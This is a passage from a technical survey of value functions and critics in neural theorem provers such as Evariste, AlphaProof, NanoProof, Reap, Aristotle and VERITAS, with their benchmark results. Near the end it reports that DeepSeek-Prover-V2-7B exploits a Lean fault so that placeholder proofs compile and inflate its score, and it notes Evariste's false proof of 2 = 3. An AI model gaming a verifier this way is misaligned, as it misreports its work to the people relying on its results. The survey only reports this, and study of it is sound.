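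Soft targets clearly beat hard ones only on Equations, where the gap is 15 points, or 24 identities. On the Metamath test theorems, the two tie. Lample and colleagues report one training run and one evaluation per setting, without error bars, because repeating them would have cost too much. Small gaps are therefore hard to interpret. When they fixed the search settings instead of drawing them at random, the Metamath result rose by 1.2 points on validation and fell by 1.2 on test. Hard targets did worse on Equations than no value function, but only by four identities.

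Lample and colleagues' explanation for that finding is that a target of 0 for every unsolved goal is too pessimistic. They don't explain why the pessimism did less damage on Metamath, but the starting points differed. Before online training, Evariste could prove 61% of the Metamath validation theorems within eight attempts. On Equations, a model without online training never proved more than 36% of the identities, even after far more attempts. Most early searches there failed, so hard targets would have trained the network to score nearly every goal in them close to 0. The selection rule would then make things worse, because tried tactics would have values near 0 while untried ones kept their default of 0.5. The search would spread out across new tactics instead of following up on tried ones, even though these identities often need dozens of steps in a row.

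The choice of proofs used to train the policy also mattered. On Equations, training on the shortest proofs instead of all the proofs found raised the result from 40.6% to 78.1%, three times the gain from the value function. On the Metamath test theorems, the corresponding change added 2.6 points, half the gain from the value function.

### Online training

GPT-f alternated between long rounds of searching and retraining, whereas Evariste does both at once. Many copies of the prover search for proofs while other machines train the network on the results, and the provers load the updated network every five minutes. On Equations, updating every five minutes worked better than every hour, which worked better than every six hours.

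Lample and colleagues report that their prover, when trained only on human proofs, could prove 65.4% of the Metamath validation theorems in 32 attempts. During online training, it attempted the same theorems repeatedly and proved 82.6% of them at least once. It had no proofs of these theorems to learn from, but it could learn from its own attempts. The test theorems are a better measure of general improvement because the prover hadn't attempted them in training. On those, online training raised the share proved in 32 attempts from 61.2% to 72.4%.

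Extra attempts don't explain the whole rise on the validation theorems. In a smaller experiment, a prover with a fixed network levelled off at 66%, while one that kept learning passed 74% given the same number of attempts. But online training changed the policy and the value function together, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the scores. The starting figure of 65.4%, from before Lample and colleagues trained the value function, was already well above GPT-f's 56.5%. Evariste's searches could also grow to 10,000 goals, whereas GPT-f stopped after 256 expansions.

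In Lean, Evariste proved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems in 64 attempts, compared with 36.6% for OpenAI's Lean prover. These were records in 2022. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) covers HTPS as background, as part of a line of work from GPT-f to AlphaProof.

### Estimates learned from estimates

In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means learning an estimate partly from other estimates. AlphaZero trains its value network without bootstrapping. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains, the target for every position is the final result, so it is available only when the game ends. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, describes such results as unbiased but highly variable, and trains on the search's own estimate instead. Many programs combine the two kinds of target. In *Belief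 Embedding Tree Search* (2026), a setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the target gives to later rewards versus the search's estimates.

Bootstrapping has an additional advantage in theorem proving. An unsuccessful proof search usually ends because the budget ran out, so whether a goal gets a hard target of 0 depends as much on the budget the designers set as on the goal itself.

Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, describe training on a search's estimates as amortizing the search. They tested their program on a chain of 11 states with 100 actions at each, most of which end the attempt, much as most tactics don't lead to a proof. With small search budgets, it was more reliable than a program modelled on AlphaZero, and with large budgets both succeeded. The same description fits HTPS. Evariste's value network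 learned to predict, from a goal's text, the estimate that a search of 1,000 to 10,000 goals had produced for it, just as AlphaGo's value network replaced a hundred played-out games with one pass.

Bootstrapping weakens the claim that the network learned its scores from outcomes. If a search solves nothing below a goal and rules nothing out, the goal's training target comes entirely from the network's own earlier scores. If this happened often enough, the scores could be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

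But bootstrapping also lets a score depend on events further in the future. Suppose an identity needs 90 steps and one search can cover about 30. With hard targets, a goal 60 steps from the end always gets 0. With soft targets, goals in the last 30 steps first get high scores from finished proofs. Searches that start 60 steps from the end then reach those goals and pass their scores back, and later searches do the same from 90 steps away. The network can learn to give a high score to a goal from which no search has reached a proof. Evariste's results are consistent with this, since soft targets helped most on Equations, where some of its proofs took more than a hundred steps. Lample and colleagues didn't break the comparison down by proof length, so other differences between the environments could be responsible.

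On balance, soft targets strengthen the claim that the score is about future outcomes, provided that enough searches end in solved and invalid goals to correct the estimates. A soft target is closer to whether the prover would close the goal if it kept working, whereas a hard target records whether it closed the goal before one search stopped.

In either case, the score is ultimately based on whether the verifier accepts a proof. An early version of Equations checked numerical statements approximately, which let Evariste prove 2 = 3 by applying exponentials to both sides until the computer rounded both to 0. Lample and colleagues fixed this by allowing numerical checks only for rational numbers. A value function trained before such a fix would have learned high scores for false statements. Those scores would stay high after the fix until the function was trained further, and with soft targets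 they could meanwhile enter the training targets of other goals.

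## AlphaProof and provers built like it

HTPS estimates the chance that the prover will close a goal. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, belongs to a group of provers that mostly estimate how much of the proof remains. Two of these, NanoProof and Reap, are open systems with searches modelled on AlphaProof's. Their published details show how this kind of score works. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, searches in much the same way but learns its scores from different examples.

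### The AlphaZero pattern in Lean

AlphaZero learns a game with one network that outputs both a policy and a value function. A tree search uses both to choose each move, and the program then trains the network on the moves the search ranked highest and the result of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the program gets better without human games to imitate.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with the AlphaZero algorithm. Tactics take the place of game moves. To get enough problems, DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from informal mathematics into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, and every verified proof was used for further training. Searching for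 disproofs as well makes sense because automatic translation can turn a true claim into a false one.

A tactic in a proof is only as good as the hardest goal it leaves, because the prover has to prove all of them, much as a chess move is only as good as the opponent's best reply. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a search designed for this reason to pick the tactic that seems closest to a proof, and then to favour whichever of the resulting goals seems farthest from one. If that goal turns out to be impossible, the prover has not yet spent much effort on the others.

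Games and proofs also differ in when the program has to commit. A game program runs a new search at every turn because it must make a move before it sees the reply. A prover commits to nothing until it has a whole proof, so it can run a single search per theorem. Kripner and Straka give this as AlphaProof's reason for progressive sampling, in which the search returns to a goal and asks the policy for more tactics. In Reap, the search may do so whenever

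M(s) ≤ C × N(s)^α

N(s) is the number of visits to the state, M(s) is the number of times the search has already called the network there, and C and α are settings. NanoProof sets C to 0.1 and α to 0.6 and draws tactics in batches of six. With these settings, a state gets its second batch after 47 visits and its third after 148. A GPT-f search usually drew only one batch per goal.

The difference in training labels is harder to handle. Unlike a finished game, a proof search that runs out of time has no result, so the designers have to decide what, if anything, the value function should learn from it.

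### The 2024 olympiad and training on a single problem

AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including one that only five contestants solved. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. The programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

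AlphaProof kept training during the contest. According to Google DeepMind, it generated variations of the contest problems and learned from its proofs of them until it found a full solution. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* defines this technique, test-time reinforcement learning, as adapting the model to a specific problem while it is in use. Rute (2024), on the Lean community's chat forum, relays examples of such variations that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in a podcast. AlphaProof might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some bound.

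AlphaProof needs the variants because it gets no reward from the original problem until it solves it, when training on variants is no longer necessary. It can prove an easier variant sooner, and training on that proof changes the tactics that the network proposes for the original problem. Since AlphaProof uses its ordinary training loop here, the scores presumably change as well. A state that scored poorly on the first day may score well on the second, and the search will then spend more time on it.

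Cached scores can therefore be updated while the prover is still working on a problem. But the new scores are based on proofs of other statements, which can be misleading. Suppose the problem makes a claim about all natural numbers and the variant restricts it to numbers below 10. Checking ten cases proves the variant, so the network may learn that splitting into cases brings a proof close to its end, which is false for the original problem.

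Training for each problem takes a lot of compute. Kripner and Straka put it at 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). That is 122,000 TPU-days for the 244 test problems in miniF2F, compared with 80,000 for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning run. It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from updating the value function's scores. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* mentions that an extension of Kimina-Prover also uses test-time reinforcement learning. Kimina-Prover writes whole proofs instead of searching tactic by tactic, so the technique can work without a value function for unfinished proofs. Better tactics may account for most of the gain in AlphaProof too.

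### What NanoProof's score predicts

NanoProof's critic predicts how deep the rest of the proof tree will be, although people often describe a prover's value function as predicting the chance of success. The critic assigns probabilities to 64 bins, one for each depth from 1 to 64, with no bin for the case where the prover never finishes the proof. The score is the average depth weighted by these probabilities.

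The training data contain no examples that would need such a bin. During reinforcement learning, NanoProof saves its successful proofs in a replay buffer, a store of past results from which it draws training examples, and it saves nothing from failed searches. Every state the critic learns from has a known proof, and the label is the depth of that proof. So the network approximates

E[depth | s, the prover found a proof of s]

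The usual value function would also average over failures, but when the reward only counts steps, it isn't obvious what number to assign to a failure. OpenAI's Lean prover assigned unfinished states to the lowest bucket, whereas NanoProof leaves them out.

The prover rarely finishes the earlier state P and nearly always finishes Q, but a critic trained this way would rank P higher because P's few successful proofs are shorter. OpenAI's buckets would rank Q far higher. In practice the two rankings probably agree more often than this example suggests, because a longer proof gives the prover more chances to go wrong. The lack of false goals in the training data is a more serious problem, and it is unavoidable because a verified proof can't contain any. The critic's score for 6 = 5 is therefore extrapolated from true goals, and some of the most similar ones, such as 4 + 1 = 5, can be proved in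 one step.

"Length conditional on success" therefore describes NanoProof's score almost accurately, but the length isn't always that of a proof the prover found, because NanoProof removes redundant tactics before saving a proof. In one representative run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One proof of x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) went from 30 tactics to 3, so the label for that theorem is 3, although the prover took 30 steps. The pruned length is closer to the number of steps needed by a prover that avoids redundant tactics than to the number this policy is likely to take next time.

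Some of the critic's labels concern the end of a proof but aren't outcome feedback, because they come from human proofs rather than the prover's own attempts. Before reinforcement learning, Kripner and Straka trained the network on about 258,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib. The critic's label for each step was the depth of the rest of the proof, so at the start of reinforcement learning the critic predicts how far a human author was from finishing. These steps still make up 10% of the data during reinforcement learning.

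Even that distance depends on a convention for counting steps. Kripner and colleagues built the LeanTree dataset by splitting compact human proofs into small steps that suit a search. One of their examples is a single tactic containing a nested proof that makes three rewrites in one line. Under the current version's rules, this becomes four steps, whereas a critic trained on the proof as originally written would learn a depth of one.

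A label also depends on what the verifier accepts, as Evariste's proof of 2 = 3 showed. In Kripner and colleagues' work, an early version of the software connecting the prover to Lean didn't run the kernel's check after each tactic, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F problems. They fixed the check and also verified the final proofs in Lean itself.

The search partly makes up for what the network didn't learn about failure. Each tactic adds one to the depth estimate. Suppose the network predicts 4 for a false goal and for every state the search reaches from it. Three levels down, the estimate along that path is 3 + 4 = 7, and it keeps growing as the search goes deeper. Averaging over visits slows the growth, but the goal gradually falls in rank even though the network's predictions stay at 4. A critic trained on failures might have saved this search time.

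NanoProof proves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts, with 512 search iterations per attempt. By Kripner and Straka's rough estimate, it used about 63,000 times less computation than AlphaProof. They say the only component they removed to measure its effect was diverse tactic sampling, a way of avoiding duplicate tactics. They therefore have no result for NanoProof without its critic, so it is unknown how much of the 50.8% depends on the critic.

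NanoProof's settings suggest that the critic has a lot of influence on the search. The program flattens the policy's preferences with a temperature of 200. If it divides the log-probabilities by this number, as is usual, a tactic that the policy considers a hundred times more likely than another gets a weight only about 2% higher. The policy still determines which tactics are available, but the search chooses among them almost entirely by the critic's depth estimates and how often it has tried each tactic. Only an ablation would show whether the critic's influence improves the search.

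### Depth against total steps

Suppose one tactic leaves three goals with remaining depths of 2, 3 and 9, and another leaves one goal with a remaining depth of 11. For simplicity, assume each goal's proof is a single chain of steps, so its depth is also its number of steps. The totals below include the tactic itself.

| Tactic | Depths of the goals it leaves | Depth of the whole proof | Total steps |
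|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 9 = 15 |
| Rival | 11 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

The first tactic scores better on depth and the other scores better on total steps, though both numbers are correct predictions about the same two proofs. The LeanTree dataset stores the size and depth of the remaining proof at every node, so Kripner and Straka could have trained a critic on either one using the same human proofs.

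Total steps are closer than depth to what the search budget limits. Even a prover that always chose the right tactic would need 15 expansions to finish the first proof and 12 for the rival, so with a limit of 13 it could complete only the rival. If many machines can work on separate goals at once, elapsed time is closer to depth, and the first tactic is the better choice. Total steps may also predict the chance of success better. If each step independently works 95% of the time, the goals left by the first tactic all close with a probability of 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, compared with 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57, for the rival. HTPS's product rule would therefore also favor the rival.

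The depth estimate also misses some kinds of progress. When the prover closes the goals of depth 2 and 3, the number of steps left falls from 14 to 9, but the depth estimate doesn't change, because the hardest goal is still open. A tactic that leaves ten goals of depth 9 gets the same score as one that leaves a single such goal.

The hardest-goal rule can also underestimate the average depth, because the network predicts an average for each goal, and the larger of two averages can be smaller than the average of the larger value. Suppose a tactic leaves two independent goals, each of which takes either 2 or 10 steps with equal probability. Each goal averages 6 steps, so the rule gives 6. But at least one goal takes 10 steps three times out of four, so the true average depth is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8. Adding up total steps avoids this error, because the average total is 6 + 6 = 12 whether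 or not the goals are independent.

Reap applies the hardest-goal rule and counts any goal it hasn't evaluated yet as needing no steps. If it has evaluated only the goals of depth 2 and 3 in the example, the first tactic appears to need a depth of 1 + 3 = 4. The estimate rises to 10 when the search reaches the third goal. Reap's selection rule favours goals it hasn't visited, so the underestimate shouldn't last long.

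Wang and colleagues' search scores each tactic by converting the estimated depth D of the proof that remains after it into γ^D, where γ is a discount below 1, and adding a bonus for tactics it has tried less often. With NanoProof's discount of 0.98, a depth of 9 becomes about 0.83 and a depth of 11 about 0.80. These would be the probabilities of success if each level of the proof had a 2% chance of failing. The search therefore uses a number that behaves like a chance of success, but it calculates that number from estimated depth alone, not from how often similar goals failed.

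### Fewer steps with more in each

Reap's model, Reaper-1, also learns from verified successes alone, with a penalty of one unit per tactic. It proves 79.9% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts. The gap between this and NanoProof's result is weak evidence about how their value functions compare, because Reaper-1 started from a pre-trained Qwen model, searches with 8,192 iterations per attempt, and uses a separate, larger network to suggest relevant theorems.

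Wang and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning progressed, the model used fewer tactics per proof, but individual tactics contained more operations and made more calls to Lean's automatic solvers. Some of this looks like better mathematics, since the model more often introduced a useful intermediate claim and spent less time on repeated small rearrangements. But the penalty on each tactic also encourages the model to combine operations, because five operations incur one unit of penalty in a single tactic and five units in separate tactics.

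The value function may not be the cause. In the last stage of training, Wang and colleagues began keeping at most two successful proofs of each theorem, the ones with the lowest cost. This alone would teach the policy to do more in each tactic. The limit on a tactic's length also matters, and it ranges from 24 tokens in NanoProof to 1,024 in Reap's main tests. In both systems, the critic's number measures how many more tactics the prover must send to Lean along the longest branch. That number can fall while the proof's computing time stays the same or rises.

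### Aristotle

Aristotle uses one large language model as both policy and value function, with a marker in the prompt to select between them. As in Reap, the search picks the most promising action and then the most difficult of the resulting states. An action can contain several tactics along with comments in ordinary language, so the number of actions is an even less reliable measure of proof length than Reap's count of tactics.

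Aristotle and NanoProof train their scores on different examples. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) reports training the value function on proven states and on nearby states that the search had disproved or had failed to prove after significant effort. The search can disprove a goal by proving its negation. A proof that 6 ≠ 5, for example, makes the goal 6 = 5 a negative example that is certain to be correct. A state that the search failed to prove may still be provable, as with GPT-f's failure labels, but requiring significant effort should make such mislabeling rarer. These negative examples let the value function learn to separate good states from bad ones, which a critic trained only on successes can't learn directly.

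The model's prompt includes the actions that led to the current state and, when one is available, an informal proof. The Harmonic team point out that the history is unnecessary in theory, since what remains to be proved doesn't depend on how the prover got there, but they found that including it helped the model avoid going in circles. Because the value function uses the same prompt, it can give one proof state different scores on different paths, or with and without an informal proof. GPT-f's network couldn't do this because its only input was the goal.

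Aristotle produced verified solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, which is equivalent to a gold medal. A separate geometry solver handled one of the five. For the others, a language model wrote informal proofs, broke them into lemmas (smaller results on the way to the theorem) and translated the lemmas into Lean for the search to prove. When an attempt failed, the model revised the list of lemmas based on which ones the search had proved. Much of the choice of what to work on was therefore made in the language model's text, outside the tree search.

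Aristotle also retrained during the contest, on its attempts at the main problem and at the lemmas. A lemma may be part of the proof, so its outcome should be more informative about states that the search will reach again than the outcome of a restricted variant. Before the olympiad, the Harmonic team found that the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original model couldn't solve with the same search budget. Retraining changed both the tactics and the scores, as in AlphaProof, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the value function.

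Both systems have since contributed to research mathematics in combination with other language models. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents Aristotle's Lean proof as the first solution by an AI system to an open problem of Paul Erdős with no known earlier solution in the literature. Aristotle worked from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has solved several more of Erdős's problems. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes it as a combination of Gemini-based prover agents and verification tools such as Lean.

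These successes are weak evidence that a strong prover needs a learned score for unfinished proofs. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs and revises them until Lean accepts them, also reached gold-medal level with formal solutions at the 2025 olympiad.

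## Provers with other evaluators or none

Provers can work without a value function trained on the results of earlier attempts. They can rank unfinished proofs by the policy's own probabilities or by a language model's ratings, or they can write whole proofs without ranking anything. Some of these provers score higher on benchmarks than provers with outcome-trained value functions, but few of the comparisons isolate the evaluator's effect.

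### Ranking by the policy's own probabilities

BFS-Prover, which ByteDance released in 2025, runs a best-first search in Lean without a critic. Like the first version of GPT-f, it adds up the log-probabilities of the tactics on the path to each state, but it then divides the sum by a power of the path's length:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

L is the number of tactics on the path and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the rule is the same as GPT-f's, which favours short paths. If α is 1, the score is the average log-probability per tactic, so a long path of high-probability tactics can outrank a short path with one low-probability tactic.

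An example in *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) shows what this kind of score misses. The theorem is that n + 0 = n for every natural number n, and the prover works in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The policy gives a probability of 0.52 to a tactic that only introduces n and 0.21 to induction, which the proof needs. After the prover introduces n, the policy no longer proposes induction and instead proposes three other tactics, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

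With α at 0, induction ranks second among the four open paths, because its probability of 0.21 is less than 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.31 but more than the other two products. The correction that lets BFS-Prover search deeply would delay the right step here. With α at 1, the three unhelpful paths have average probabilities per tactic (geometric means) of 0.56, 0.36 and 0.28, so induction, still at 0.21, comes last.

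QEDCartographer estimates total proof length by adding the steps already taken to a learned estimate of the steps remaining. In one example, its estimates are 7.2, 6.1 and 7.6 for three unhelpful paths and 6.0 for induction, so it tries induction next and finds the proof.

The network behind these estimates gives a goal the value γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to close it and γ is a discount such as 0.9. The training target for a goal is

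V(s) = max over tactics of γ × (product of the values of the goals the tactic leaves)

A tactic that closes the goal leaves no subgoals, so the product of their values is 1, and a goal one step from closing gets the value γ without any explicit reward. With γ = 0.9, if a tactic leaves one goal that needs one step and another that needs five, the product is 0.9¹ × 0.9⁵ = 0.9⁶, which corresponds to six steps. This product only adds up step counts, so unlike the products in GPT-f and HTPS, it doesn't need to assume independence. The network learns first from the lengths of human proofs and later from shorter proofs that the prover finds. It also learns a value of 0 for goals where every tactic the policy proposes causes an error.

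Sanchez-Stern and colleagues compared QEDCartographer with Proverbot9001, which orders a depth-first search by the policy's probabilities. With both limited to 512 search steps, QEDCartographer proved 2,445 test theorems (21.4%) and Proverbot9001 proved 2,259 (19.8%). Without that limit, Proverbot9001 proved 2,400, only 45 fewer than QEDCartographer proved with it. In a closer comparison, they gave Proverbot9001 their other improvements but kept its original search, and QEDCartographer proved 226 more theorems than this version. The paper reports this gain as 9% in one place and 11% in another. This comparison still changes both the search algorithm and the score, so some of the gain may come from abandoning depth-first search.

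BFS-Prover proved 72.95% of the miniF2F test problems. Its successor, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 95.08% of them and 41.4% of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook problems. The 95.08% result depends on a second language model that breaks the theorem into subgoals. Without this planner, BFS-Prover-V2 proves about 86% of the miniF2F problems, still more than Reaper-1, which has a critic.

### Outcome feedback that trains only the policy

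Both BFS-Prover and the first version of GPT-f rank by probability, but BFS-Prover's probabilities contain more information about outcomes. That version of GPT-f had a policy trained only on human proofs, while ByteDance repeatedly retrained BFS-Prover's policy on proofs that its own searches had found. In the earlier proof of 3 + 2 = 5, the policy might propose 4 + 1 or 6 as the middle term. No successful proof goes through 6, so retraining makes 4 + 1 more likely and 6 less likely. A path through 6 then gets a low score because the step that proposes 6 has a low probability, although no network has evaluated the goal 6 = 5.

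Whole-proof generators depend entirely on this effect. Goedel-Prover-V2 reasons in ordinary language, writes a complete Lean proof and can revise it after reading Lean's error messages. It proves 88.1% of miniF2F without these revisions. Seed-Prover, which also builds proofs out of lemmas, reaches 99.6%. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover's successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam undergraduate competition, and two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

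A common way to train such a policy is to have it write several proofs of the same theorem and compare each proof's reward with the average reward. Suppose an accepted proof gets a reward of 1, a rejected proof gets 0, and Lean accepts two proofs out of eight. The average is then 0.25, so training raises the probability of the text in each accepted proof with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and lowers that of each rejected proof with a weight of 0.25. The average of the eight rewards estimates the theorem's value under the current policy, and training discards it after one update. A critic used only during training can estimate this value instead.

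The policy learns which continuation is better from a given proof state, which differs from how good the state is. If two states offer similar choices but one is nearly hopeless, the policy may assign the same probabilities in both. A value function would score them differently, which matters when a search has to choose between them. It matters less for a model that writes one proof from beginning to end, although such a model can still write that an approach looks hopeless and start another.

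Errors in the outcome signal can also affect the policy. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) checked proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model known to exploit a fault in how Lean reports missing steps. Some of its proofs compiled even though they relied on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. With 128 attempts per problem, the model appeared to solve 18 of 659 Putnam problems, but only 10 of the solutions were genuine. Its training probably rewarded such proofs, in which case the policy learned to produce them, much as a value function would have learned high scores from Evariste's false proof of 2 = 3.

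The benchmark scores can't show whether a value function helps, because these provers start from different base models and use different amounts of computation. Vamshi and Yang leave BFS-Prover out of their main comparison because retraining the model mixes improvements in the model with improvements in the search. Even the same model's score varies with the set-up. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, measured 84.43% on miniF2F for the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 with 64 separate attempts per problem, nearly four points below the published figure. Experiments that change the evaluator and keep the rest of the prover nearly fixed give more useful evidence.

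### A value function trained on comparisons

Li and colleagues ran one such experiment with a value function that learns from pairs of attempts. The root of their search tree is the theorem itself, and every other node is a complete but rejected proof together with Lean's error messages. The prover tries to repair the proof at the node the search picks, or writes one from scratch if the search picks the root.

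The value function learns which of two nodes deserves the next attempt. On a chain of repairs that ended in a verified proof, each later version is preferred to the earlier ones, including the root. The root in turn is preferred to every rejected proof outside the successful chains. In the standard form of this method, training adjusts the scores so that

P(a is preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(V(b) − V(a)))

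Only differences between scores affect this probability, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. The score is therefore neither a chance of success nor a number of steps. It also isn't trained to compare attempts at different theorems, because each pair comes from a single theorem. During the search, the program picks a node with probability proportional to e^V, where V is the node's score. Three nodes with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would be picked about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

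This is still outcome feedback, because a verified proof determines which node wins each comparison. As with GPT-f's failure labels, a rejected proof that was one repair from success counts the same as a hopeless one. But comparing nodes with the root fits the choice between continuing an attempt and starting again. If a rejected proof has a 5% chance of being repaired, it is worth continuing when a new proof has a 1% chance of succeeding, but not when a new proof has a 50% chance.

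Li and colleagues compared this search with one that picks nodes at random, to measure what the score added. They tested both searches with two provers, each trained to repair its own proofs. The table also includes results for the original provers, which wrote separate proofs without repairs. The first three rows give percentages, and the last two give the number of problems solved in PutnamBench, which has 660 problems from past Putnam competitions.

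| Benchmark and attempts per problem | Goedel, separate proofs | Goedel, random tree | Goedel, value function | Kimina, separate proofs | Kimina, random tree | Kimina, value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 64 | 84.43% | 84.43% | 86.89% | 77.46% | 81.15% | 81.97% |
| ProofNet, 64 | 15.63% | 23.72% | 24.26% | 14.56% | 15.63% | 15.36% |
| MathOlympiadBench, 64 | 14.72% | 30.28% | 34.44% | 7.78% | 8.61% | 8.61% |
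| PutnamBench, 64 | 32 | 63 | 63 | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| PutnamBench, 256 | 41 | 104 | 110 | 10 | 21 | 25 |

Learning to repair proofs helped far more than learning to choose which proof to repair. With 256 attempts on PutnamBench, random tree search raised Goedel's total by 63 problems, and the value function added six more. The value function helped most clearly on MathOlympiadBench, where it added 15 problems out of 360 for Goedel but none for Kimina. Several of the other differences are one or two problems, which could be chance.

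Random search is a stronger alternative than it sounds, because it already divides its attempts between new proofs and repairs. Out of 64 attempts, it returns to the root to start a new proof fewer than five times on average and spends the rest on repairs. This suits problems on which a repair is more likely to succeed than a new proof. The value function seems to have helped most on hard problems. Of the 38 miniF2F problems that the original Goedel prover couldn't solve in 64 attempts, random search solved 7 and search with the value function solved 10. But on Kimina's 55 hard problems, repeatedly repairing one attempt solved 11, as many as search with the value function.

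Computing the score takes less than 0.1% of the running time, so even a small gain can be worthwhile once training is done.

### Language models asked to judge promise

A prover can also prompt a language model for an evaluation. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) builds a prover from two inexpensive general-purpose models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, without further training. The prover first writes five complete proofs of each theorem. If Lean rejects them all, the prover keeps the steps before each error and searches from those partial proofs.

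The same language model acts as a critic in two ways. It estimates the probability that the prover can finish each new partial proof in a few steps, and the search uses this estimate to choose where to work next. Before the search begins, it also estimates the probability that the search will prove the theorem. Theorems that score below 0.1 get two rounds of search instead of ten. The critic has no training labels for this role, so its instructions define both scores. They define each score as a probability of success, which is a forecast, but that doesn't guarantee that the scores actually predict success.

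Acharya and colleagues compared the second estimate with the prover's results. With Haiku, the prover solved 2 of the 23 theorems rated below 0.1 and 25 of the 35 rated higher. With Luna, it solved 1 of the 29 rated below 0.1 and 35 of the 49 rated higher. The low success rates are partly due to the ratings themselves, because a low rating reduces the budget. However, three other provers that spent their full budgets on the low-rated theorems solved at most two of them, so the critic had mostly identified theorems that were hard for all these methods. The critic's probabilities were less accurate than its ranking. Among theorems rated between 0.3 and 0.6, the prover solved 9 of 11 with Haiku and 14 of 17 with Luna, about 82% in each case.

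The critic nevertheless didn't increase the number of proofs. VERITAS proved 212 miniF2F theorems (86.9%) with Haiku and 202 (82.8%) with Luna. Without the critic it proved 213 and 207, but the search cost 41% and 26% more. The difference of one theorem is within the variation between repeated runs, but the difference of five is probably real, since three runs with the critic gave 202, 203 and 204. This ablation removes both uses of the critic, and the version without it searched for longer, so it doesn't measure how well the critic ranks partial proofs under an equal budget.

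Ranking partial proofs couldn't have made much difference here. The trees held only about five partial proofs on average with Haiku and three with Luna, and the search found roughly 70% of its proofs by the end of its first round. Continuing beyond that round added 8 theorems with Haiku and 13 with Luna, and showing the model Lean's error messages added 4 and 5, respectively.

Vamshi and Yang's search builds a tree of proof plans in ordinary language. In each round, a model proposes four possible next steps for the chosen plan, and a critic rates each step from 0 to 100 five times. The program averages the ratings and scales the result to between 0 and 1. A prover then writes complete Lean proofs that follow each plan. The program adds the critic's rating to the share of these proofs that Lean accepts, and uses the total to choose which plan to extend.

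In the main experiment, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B filled all three roles. With 32 proof attempts per problem, it proved 84.2% of miniF2F using the full search, 82.4% by writing 32 separate proofs, and 81.6% when the search used only the critic's rating. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B showed the same pattern, with 77.1% for the full search, 75.2% for separate proofs and 73.7% for the search using only the critic's rating.

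From these figures, the critic seems useless without Lean's results, but the design makes that hard to understand. If each attempt is a proof of the whole theorem, the share accepted by Lean stays at zero until an attempt succeeds and the theorem counts as solved. Until then, the two versions of the search use the same information and should make the same choices. If so, the gap must come from some other difference between the versions or from chance, although the results are averages of five runs. The comparison also measures what Lean's results add to the critic rather than what the critic adds.

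Replacing the critic is a better test of its influence. With Goedel still writing the plans and proofs, using DeepSeek as the critic raised the result from 84.2% to 86.1%, while using Kimina lowered it to 82.7%. The critic's judgements seem to affect which theorems the system proves. DeepSeek was a better critic than Goedel, although it was a weaker prover in these experiments. But the result fell to 80.9% when DeepSeek also wrote the plans.

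These critics come closer than anything else in proof search to taste without outcome feedback, but they have had some. Vamshi and Yang's critics are theorem provers that were trained with Lean's verdicts, though to write proofs rather than to rate steps. Haiku and Luna are general-purpose models whose training probably included mathematics with checkable answers. VERITAS also shows its critic the first five attempts and Lean's response to each before asking whether the search will succeed. The critic's estimate is therefore based partly on evidence about the theorem that a value function doesn't have if it receives only a proof state.

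### AlphaProof Nexus with and without ratings

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) compares a prover with and without a separate evaluator on research problems. In the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently on a Lean file that may contain gaps. Each copy edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the copy adds a comment about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.

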